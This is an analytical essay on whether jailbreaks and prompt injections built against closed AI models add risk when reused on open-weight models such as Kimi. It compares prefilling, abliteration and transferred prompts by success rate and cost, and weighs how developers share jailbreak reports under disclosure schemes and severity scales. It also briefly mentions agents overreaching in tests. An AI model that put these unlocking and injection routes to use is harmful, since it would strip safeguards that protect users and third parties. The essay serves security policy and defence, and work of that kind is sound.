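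Hardening can also bring an attack into the open sooner, even if it played no part in the attack's invention. Suppose better hardening cuts the half-life of a typical jailbreak from 12 months to three. An attacker who would have waited 13 months to use one now uses it almost immediately. The developer of the closed model can then see the attack and fix it, but other people may also learn of it, and the fix doesn't protect old copies of open-weight models.

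### What changes when the weights are fixed

For one particular set of downloaded weights, the same calculation gives a value of 1 however long the attacker waits. The developer cannot add safeguards to a private copy, so the jailbreak never stops working on it and *h* is infinite. The copy never becomes more capable, so *t* is also infinite. Both factors in the formula therefore stay at 1.

Under the model, there is then no reason to wait, and any factor it omits can be decisive. Most of these factors favour acting soon. For example, a fixed AI model becomes less useful for hacking as companies repair the software flaws it can find.

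A jailbreaker with a private copy also doesn't have to choose between using a technique and saving it, because no company sees the prompts. Someone could use a jailbreak on a downloaded copy of Kimi today, save it for next year's Claude, and try it on each new Kimi release in the meantime. Stockpiling may therefore delay attacks on closed models without delaying private misuse of open-weight ones. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can log prompts and add filters, so a jailbreak used there might be detected and blocked.

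Prompt injection is different again because the attacker must place the text where other people's agents will read it, and a victim or security company may find and report it. If an injection works on both a poorly defended open-weight agent and a well-defended closed one, using it on the open-weight agent could expose it and make it useless against the closed one. If the closed agent is the more lucrative target, the attacker has a reason to leave the open-weight agent alone or attack it with something simpler.

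## Whether a transferred attack adds anything against an open-weight model

A jailbreak developed against a hardened closed model adds almost nothing for someone with a private copy of an open-weight model. A transferred prompt injection can matter more, because the person planting it has worse alternatives.

This formula compares a transferred attack with the best of the attacker's alternatives:

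added harm = (success rate with the transferred attack − success rate of the best alternative) × number of attempts × harm per success.

A high success rate for the transferred attack therefore proves little on its own. If the best alternative works just as often, the transferred attack adds nothing, however dangerous the model is.

### Unlocking a private copy

Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November 2026. On 9 November, FAR.AI released *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, which reports that prefilling raised harmful compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. The researchers used the same short opening for all chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Where prefilling succeeds 99.4% of the time, even a perfect jailbreak transferred from a closed model could add only 0.6 percentage points.

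Other open-weight models do little better. In their February 2026 study of prefilling, Struppek and colleagues tested 50 models from six developers on 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each. On nearly all the large recent models, at least one opening got a harmful answer to almost every request. The most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave harmful answers to 75% of them.

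This way of counting makes the attack look more effective because the attacker gets 115 tries per request. With as many tries and no prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests. But attackers don't need all 23 kinds of opening. On most of the large models, the best single kind worked on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, it worked on only about a third, but openings the researchers wrote specifically for that model raised the rate to 84%.

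The study is better evidence that the safeguards fail than that the resulting answers are dangerous, because AI judges scored the answers, most requests asked for general information, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

Attackers can also use abliteration. Kuo and colleagues tested two defences against abliteration and prefilling, though both were designed to resist retraining. TAR simulates retraining attacks while the model is learning to refuse, so that its refusals survive them. SEAM links the model's harmful and ordinary abilities, so that harmful retraining destroys its ordinary abilities too.

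The main experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and three standard collections of harmful requests. The ranges below cover the three collections:

| Version of the model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 5–13% | 10–20% | 85–97% |
| With SEAM | 0–2% | 6–10% | 73–96% |
| With TAR | 4–29% | 9–27% | 26–62% |

SEAM barely slowed abliteration. TAR resisted it better, though its harmful-answer rate reached 77% in a second breakdown in the paper. Across all the models, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026 version) reports that the rate rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The "under 10%" figure makes the defences look slightly better than they were, since the TAR model answered 29% of one collection harmfully without any attack.

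Prefilling did far worse here than in FAR.AI's tests, probably because Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening throughout. Generic openings also had an average success rate of only about 20% in tests by Struppek and colleagues.

The abliteration figures count a request as a success if any of up to 96 settings worked on it, so they overstate what a single edited copy can do. An attacker who prepares can still come close to them, because ten settings chosen in advance using other requests achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate. The models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Kuo and colleagues also built a defence specifically against abliteration, but it cut the success of both attacks by only 10–20%.

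Abliteration might become harder as developers improve their safety training. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models from four open-weight families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model got the same budget of editing attempts and was then tested on 972 harmful requests. After one group of methods, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After another method, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Refusal has therefore become harder to remove from some models but not from others, and an attacker with a larger budget might remove more of it. If developers make refusal permanent, attackers will have more use for borrowed prompts.

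A beginner doesn't need to know how to do the editing. Young notes that people have published many abliterated models that anyone can download, and Struppek and colleagues used one to write most of the openings in their study. A beginner's best alternative to a borrowed jailbreak may therefore be to download one of these models.

### What an unlocked model may lose

A transferred jailbreak could still be useful if it left the model more capable than prefilling or abliteration does. Struppek and colleagues found that prefilling can greatly reduce a model's capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but the general-purpose prefilled openings that worked on it also made it skip its reasoning, and its score fell by 10 to 54 points. An opening written for that model lowered its score by only about 5 points. The two Qwen3-Next models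 lost little or nothing under most openings.

Abliteration gave better answers than prefilling on some models and worse answers on others. An AI judge comparing pairs of harmful answers preferred those from abliterated copies 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen3-Next models, but preferred the prefilled answers 87% of the time for gpt-oss-120b. Someone with the weights can try both methods and keep whichever works better, so a transferred prompt has to beat the better of the two to add anything.

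So a transferred prompt might still help with hard technical work, where an attacker needs the model's full reasoning, but nobody seems to have measured how much. That would require testing a jailbreak developed against a hardened closed model, an abliterated copy of the open-weight model and a well-designed prefill on the same difficult tasks.

### Using someone else's copy

Running a private copy of the strongest open-weight models takes powerful hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The official weights for its predecessor, Kimi K3, use four bits per parameter. In that format, K3.1 Pro's weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes, and a home graphics card can hold only a small fraction of that. Most people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, whose copy they cannot edit.

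Hosts differ in how much control they give customers and in the filters they add. Some let customers supply the start of the model's answer, an option the prefilling study found in several providers' APIs, while others offer only a chat window. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and on a third-party service that ran the official weights without one. The model's reasoning was on in one test and off in the other, so differences between the results cannot be attributed to the filter alone. Still, the audit confirms that a customer who meets a filter on one service can find the same model without it on another.

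FAR.AI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an idea of what a borrowed prompt saves such a customer. Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's official service, without running a copy themselves. It refused every direct request. They then broke it in three ways:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker needed to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
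| A new prompt claiming special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the standing instructions |
| Prefilling | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

The borrowed prompt was the quickest attack here, and prefilling took ten times as long, so a transferred attack can save time even where prefilling is available. But this one saved only half an hour compared with writing a new prompt, and it did not come from a hardened closed model. Stronger attacks from elsewhere add little as long as hosts run models that old public prompts can break.

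### Weakly defended closed models

An attacker who cannot get help from one model may also turn to another company's closed model. FAR.AI measured how much this costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) and described the method in the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

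| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For cyber attacks alone, finding a jailbreak for Grok cost $24. These figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the labour of building it. They also cover only fixed prompts. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they expect to work better against the strongest models. In a check against human labels, their automatic judges missed about a quarter of genuine jailbreaks, so the real counts may be higher. The tests took place in June and July 2026, and newer versions of these models may be easier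 or harder to jailbreak. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

A transferred attack is worth roughly no more than the cost of finding one directly. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak for Fable 5 that also works on Grok 4.5. An attacker who wants to use Grok and has a toolkit like FAR.AI's saves about $58 by reusing that jailbreak. An attacker without a toolkit also saves the cost of building one, but may find a working prompt in a public forum instead.

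An attack on a hosted open-weight model is also worth no more than the price of the cheapest adequate alternative anywhere, and many such alternatives are cheap. A host could surround Kimi with filters as strong as Anthropic's, and a ready-made way through them might then be worth thousands of dollars. But few people would pay that if another host offered the same model without filters.

### Where the attacker cannot choose the model

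So far, the attacker has wanted help from a model and could choose which one to use. In prompt injection, the attacker wants something the victim has, so they must attack the model the victim uses. For example, if a company's purchasing agent runs on Qwen, a thief who wants the company's money has to deceive that agent, because an abliterated copy of Qwen on the thief's own computer has no access to the company's accounts.

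The same is true of some attacks on products built on open-weight models. Suppose a travel company builds its customer assistant on an open-weight model, and an attacker poses as a customer. An attacker who only gets the assistant to write malware gains nothing, because their own copy of the model could have written it. But they do gain something if they get the assistant to reveal other customers' bookings or issue a false refund, which their own copy couldn't do.

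The table compares four situations:

| Case | What the attacker controls | Cheapest route | What a transferred attack adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a private copy | The weights, the prompt and the start of the answer | Prefilling, abliteration or an already unlocked copy | Almost nothing, unless it preserves more of the model's ability |
| Misuse of a hosted service | The prompt, and on some services the start of the answer | An old public prompt, prefilling or a laxer host | Some saving of time, mostly for beginners |
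| Injection into someone else's agent | Text that the agent will read | A simple injection, perhaps rehearsed on a private copy of the same model | Potentially a lot, if the agent resists simple injections or the attacker doesn't know which model it uses |
| Attack on a product built on an open-weight model | Usually only the customer's messages | Known prompts, rehearsed on a private copy | Little if the aim is harmful text; possibly a lot if the product has private data or can spend money |

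In the last two cases, testing an attack on a private copy has limits because the attacker doesn't see the company's instructions, filters or tools, and often cannot tell which model is running.

A transferred attack can be the only practical option for an attacker who lacks the skill to write an injection that beats a well-trained agent. For a skilled attacker, it is one of several injections they could try.

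### An injection worked through

Suppose that an attacker hides an injection on a popular web page, and that 1,000 agents read it before someone removes it. All the agents run open-weight models. Of these, 700 use a weakly defended model and 300 use a better-defended one. The attacker has two choices:

- **A home-made injection**, refined on a private copy of the weak model. It works on 50% of the weak agents but only 5% of the better-defended ones.
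- **A borrowed injection**, which somebody first developed against a hardened closed model. It works on 55% of the weak agents and 40% of the better-defended ones.

Suppose also that one hijacked agent in ten has access to something worth stealing. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in Gray Swan's competition, where attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on a wide range of other models.

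| Injection | Weak agents hijacked | Better-defended agents hijacked | Total | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made | 350 | 15 | 365 | About 37 |
| Borrowed | 385 | 120 | 505 | About 51 |

The borrowed injection causes about 14 more thefts, an increase of 38%. Three-quarters of the additional hijackings affect the better-defended agents. If all 1,000 agents had used the weak model, the borrowed injection would have raised the number of thefts only from 50 to 55. Transferred injections therefore add the most risk for open-weight users whose models already stop simple injections.

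The attacker could narrow the gap by refining a second injection on the better-defended model, which is also open-weight. If that injection works on 30% of the better-defended agents, and the attacker can put both texts on the page without either interfering with the other, they hijack at least 440 agents. The borrowed injection would then add only six or seven thefts, and its main benefit would be to save the attacker the second search.

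Limiting what agents can reach makes a bigger difference than the choice of injection. If only one hijacked agent in a hundred had access to anything worth stealing, the borrowed injection would lead to about five thefts, compared with 37 from the home-made injection when access was looser.

### Ability and access

A jailbreak cannot give a model abilities it lacks. NIST reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

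However, the gap in ability is only a matter of months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a UK AISI estimate that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Kimi model matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had reduced its offensive cyber abilities before release, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*.

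A more capable open-weight model makes easy unlocking more serious, but it doesn't make transferred jailbreaks more important. Greater capability raises the harm per success in the formula. If abliteration or prefilling already works almost every time, though, a transferred attack can barely raise the success rate, so it adds almost no harm. For private copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a short prefill is a much greater concern than anything an attacker might learn from breaking Claude.

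A hijacked agent can do damage with less ability because it already has access. Forwarding a confidential file takes one ordinary command that even a weak model can carry out. The possible damage depends on which files, accounts and tools the user has connected.

More capable open-weight models may make this worse because people may connect them to more of their systems. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. A company choosing a coding agent could reasonably pick the open-weight one and give it access to its source code. Penligent, which sells security services, cites Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 can be too proactive when instructions are unclear and may make decisions the user did not expect. Penligent accepts that the warning doesn't prove a vulnerability, but an attacker can do more with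 a hijacked agent if it looks for passwords when it meets a login error.

### Real incidents

There appears to be no documented case of an attack developed on a hardened closed model going on to cause harm through an open-weight one. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers using AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and of states using them for cyber attacks, but these cases don't show that anyone needed a jailbreak developed on a hardened model.

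The nearest example of a transferred attack is the old DeepSeek jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it passed from one open-weight model to another, and testers were the ones who reused it. FAR.AI's leaderboard team used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its tests, and used open-weight models to rate them because closed models often refused. Legitimate researchers who need a model without limits already use open-weight models, and criminals can do the same.

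The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence against harm from transferred injections than from transferred jailbreaks. A good explanation for the lack of jailbreak cases is that people who have the weights don't need transferred prompts. The victim of an injection, however, may never notice that the agent obeyed someone else, and an investigator who finds the planted text usually can't tell which model its author practised on. Transferred injections could already be doing some harm that nobody has traced to them.

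## Who is told when one attack affects several developers

When one attack works on several developers' models, a developer that learns of it can protect only its own users, so the other developers need a warning. The software industry has had a way of passing on such warnings since 1988. AI developers have only partial arrangements, and these mostly leave out the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models.

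### How software companies handle a shared flaw

Coordinated disclosure means telling every affected party about a flaw in private, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, as the model for AI. Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw in a piece of code that five companies build into their products. In outline, the process works like this:

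1. The researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC.
2. CERT/CC privately tells all five companies.
3. Everyone accepts an embargo, a period of silence that traditionally lasts a few months. The researcher can still discuss the flaw privately with anyone else it affects.
4. The companies prepare and release their fixes, with CERT/CC as go-between.
5. CERT/CC publishes an advisory, and the researcher is free to publish too.

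No company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely, because the embargo ends even if the company dislikes the result. Researchers and companies reached this compromise only after a long struggle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that software companies are now undoing it by attaching non-disclosure agreements to their bounties.

Disclosure is harder to coordinate for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A coordinator can often tell which products contain a faulty piece of code, but can be sure which models a jailbreak works on only by trying it on each one. This testing usually breaks the developers' usage policies, and the legal protection that companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

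### One jailbreak, five companies

Now suppose the researcher has a universal jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons from Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi. No organization does CERT/CC's job of coordinating disclosure, so the researcher has to contact each company separately.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes admit only selected researchers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who has signed with Anthropic and wants to warn OpenAI would be wise to ask Anthropic first, which lets Anthropic decide whether its competitor learns of the flaw.

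Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which cover traditional security flaws such as those that give access to other people's accounts. A prompt injection that steals a user's files might qualify. Google says it doubts that jailbreaks can be fixed quickly, and it prefers people to use the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button with a few labels, and a form for reporting illegal content with a warning that completing it did not guarantee action. Neither had room for a description of the method. Slow fixes would not justify turning away reports, because Google cannot start work on a flaw it does not know about.

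SpaceXAI accepts reports about its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may partly explain this silence, because a record of the warning could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, so to report an attack on Kimi, the researcher would have to find a contact at Moonshot, who might not reply.

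The researcher could share the jailbreak more easily if it helped with cyberattacks and worked on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic opened a channel for such reports in the summer of 2026. It offers no payment, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Whether a researcher can tell OpenAI or Moonshot about a flaw in Claude therefore depends on what the flaw helps an attacker do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of government pressure, not because the risk is different.

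Non-disclosure agreements keep researchers from giving attackers a working jailbreak, which justifies silence until the developer has fixed the problem. Open-weight models are a reason for longer silence, because a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on every downloaded copy of Kimi. That is a reason to keep the prompt from the public, but stopping the researcher from privately warning Moonshot doesn't protect Kimi's users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms that would address both concerns. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix and could warn governments and other affected developers.

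Even after a finder tells every affected developer, the developers still need to act together. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured test environment with live internet access. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July and that they then made separate announcements over seven weeks, with Google last. For months the public took one supplier's mistake for several unrelated incidents. No jailbreak was involved, but developers could disclose a shared jailbreak one at a time in the same way. The first company's announcement might then tell attackers what to try on companies that had not finished their fixes.

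### Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic's cyber channel grew out of a dispute over a single jailbreak report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

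The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June placed export controls on both models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* reports that the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, even Anthropic's own employees. Because the order applied immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, the company withdrew both models from everyone. Hall blamed Pliny's post for the order, but Anthropic and The Hacker News trace it to Amazon's report.

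Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

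Fable 5 had blocked such work because Anthropic sets its classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin means that a jailbreak can get some blocked requests through without enabling anything dangerous. In Anthropic's view, every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to that point had let through only requests within the margin.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It also blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier may have done more to satisfy the government than to keep those vulnerabilities from attackers.

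On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

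Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in finding the report minor. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement supports Anthropic's claims about the safeguards, but the comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's own.

### A shared technique or a shared answer

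Anthropic tested models made by OpenAI and Moonshot, but its account describes no warning to either company. Whether they needed one depends on whether Amazon's technique also gets past their models' safeguards. Anthropic designed the comparison to find out whether weaker models could give the same answers as the jailbroken Fable 5, not to test the technique against those safeguards.

The difference shows up when someone tries both a plain request and the jailbreak on the second model:

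| Second model's response | What it means | Does its developer need a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer to a plain request | There is no safeguard for the technique to defeat, and the original jailbreak adds little to what attackers have | Not about the technique |
| Refuses the plain request but answers when someone uses the technique | The technique transfers | Yes |
| Refuses both | The technique does not transfer, at least in this form | No |
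| Tries to help when someone uses the technique, but lacks the ability | The technique transfers and does little harm for now | Yes, before a more capable version comes out |

If Kimi K2.7 found the vulnerabilities when Anthropic simply asked, it belongs in the top row. That seems likely for mostly defensive work, although Anthropic does not describe how it prompted the other models. The Fable 5 case is therefore good evidence for the baseline view, since a jailbreak that led to users losing access to two models apparently gave attackers nothing they could not get from a model they could download for free. It is not evidence for or against downward transfer.

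A shared answer means even less with prompt injection. Forwarding an email is an ordinary ability that any agent has, but it becomes a security problem when the agent does it on a stranger's orders. If an injection developed against Claude also works on a Qwen agent, Alibaba needs to know, even though every model can perform the resulting action.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the July draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

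- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
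- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may not lower the final level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick remedy, a single output is dangerous enough by itself, or the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with other unfixed flaws.

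In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that would have been rated higher in December 2021 is rated CJS-0 today because it no longer adds any capability, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

By this reasoning, and on Anthropic's own evidence, Amazon's report should rate CJS-0 or close to it. The principle is sound, though readers may be wary of a scale that gives such a low rating to the report that led to the shutdown of its main author's best models. Each time a stronger open-weight model comes out, jailbreaks of closed models should score lower, because attackers already have better tools. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, which suggests that the open-weight models available to attackers improved a lot in 2026.

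Breadth on this scale measures the range of tasks a jailbreak helps with, not the number of models it works on. A technique that works only on Fable 5 gets the same breadth score as one that works on every leading model if both help with the same range of tasks. Assessors could use their discretion to raise the second technique's rating, but Anthropic's examples of when to do so don't include other developers' models. Under the draft, a technique could even score lower because it works on more models. If it works on five companies' models, each company might argue that the other four are tools attackers already have. Anthropic would need to specify whether the comparison is with other models behaving as their developers intended or with other models that have been jailbroken.

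0DIN does count transfer. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, a jailbreak receives a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *R* is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. 0DIN caps the number of vendors at five and models at 31. Breaking models from several companies counts for more than breaking several models from one.

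If two jailbreaks both work on 60% of subjects and give answers of 80% quality, one that affects three models from a single vendor scores 4.8, while one that affects 25 models from all five vendors scores 7.9. Transfer alone accounts for the difference, which would not appear on Anthropic's breadth axis.

0DIN's formula has the opposite gap, because it has no term for what attackers can already do. A jailbreak gains points for working on an open-weight model even if anyone with the weights can unlock the model more easily. 0DIN addresses the most extreme version of this problem with an entry rule. A jailbreak must work on at least one model that is not from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because 0DIN considers those companies' models too willing to break their own policies.

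In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a third rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, and says it grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. If "scope" means only the range of harmful tasks, as it does in that draft, transfer still does not count towards the rating. Ferreira's description leaves open whether "scope" also covers the range of affected models, which would fill this gap.

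None of these scales suits prompt injection. Anthropic designed its scale for cyber jailbreaks, so an injection that makes an agent forward a confidential file would show no capability gain and rate CJS-0. Developers therefore have no common rating for the attacks that are most likely to do extra harm when they transfer.

### Who would hear under each proposal

Five existing or proposed arrangements could carry a warning from one developer to another. They differ most in whom they reach.

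Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year round, check who submitted them and grade each jailbreak against a standard rubric. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo. Developers could also use it to exchange defences, such as a shared dataset for training classifiers. Once the embargo ended, the finder could publish the jailbreak and collect a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearing house would publish how long each company took to fix its models. "All affected" developers should include Moonshot or DeepSeek whenever their models are vulnerable. But someone would have to test those models, and companies that pay for the clearing house might object to sharing its contents with rivals that don't pay.

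FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 by researchers at six American universities, sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process. This helps because CERT/CC already deals with many vendors at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no restriction on which vendors those may be. But the tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to engage, and a company that ignores emails from researchers may also ignore CERT/CC.

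The Frontier Model Forum has the most developed arrangement for sharing between companies. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and generating training data to close known gaps. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

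The six companies in the agreement are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of them have published open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The agreement does not include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak of the four closed models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Some of the developers with the most to fix are therefore outside the group that shares jailbreaks. The Forum plans to extend sharing to other frontier companies, beginning with a pilot, but has not named them.

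Transluce, the research organisation that trained small models as attackers, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, for what it finds in its own tests. It generally tells the affected developer first and publishes within 60 days. If it believes a flaw may transfer to other models, it may also tell other developers and the companies that host affected models. It may withhold details from the public when they would help attackers more than defenders, and it gives open-weight models, whose flaws may be impossible to patch, as an example.

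Two other provisions could leave open-weight developers out. Transluce may skip the advance warning for a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy protecting researchers. It also defines a security vulnerability partly by whether a feasible technical fix exists, and it is debatable whether one exists for weights people have already downloaded. However, it lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability.

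An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities across US government agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part, and separately to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. The clearing house might pass warnings on to other American developers, but it is unlikely to warn companies in China.

| Arrangement | Who would hear | Chinese open-weight developers |
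|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | All affected developers and relevant governments | Included in principle, but it does not yet exist |
| FLARE-AI | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts | Possible, if they respond |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American companies | Not included |
| Transluce's policy | The affected developer, and possibly other developers and hosts | Possible, at Transluce's discretion |
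| US government clearing house | US agencies and participating companies | Unlikely |

### Whether to tell open-weight developers

The reason to warn developers of open-weight models is that attackers can target more than one company's models. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Kimi, and a prompt injection planted on a web page may affect agents built on either. Many users of Chinese open-weight models also live outside China, so leaving Alibaba out of a warning can harm an American company whose purchasing agent runs on Qwen. A developer can do only a limited amount for people with older copies, but it can at least prepare its next release for the attack.

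The main argument against warning more developers is that the warning could leak. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it during the embargo, the risk of a leak is about 6% with three companies and 22% with twelve. A leak could hurt the users of every affected model, including closed models whose developers would otherwise have fixed the problem quietly.

A recipient might also use the attack, or pass it to a government that would. American and Chinese developers each have reason to suspect the other of this, since Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks to US officials and a Chinese developer may be obliged to tell its own government. American companies also have a legal worry, because their government has already treated foreigners' access to Fable 5 as an export control matter. A lawyer might well advise them against sending Moonshot working jailbreak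 prompts for that model.

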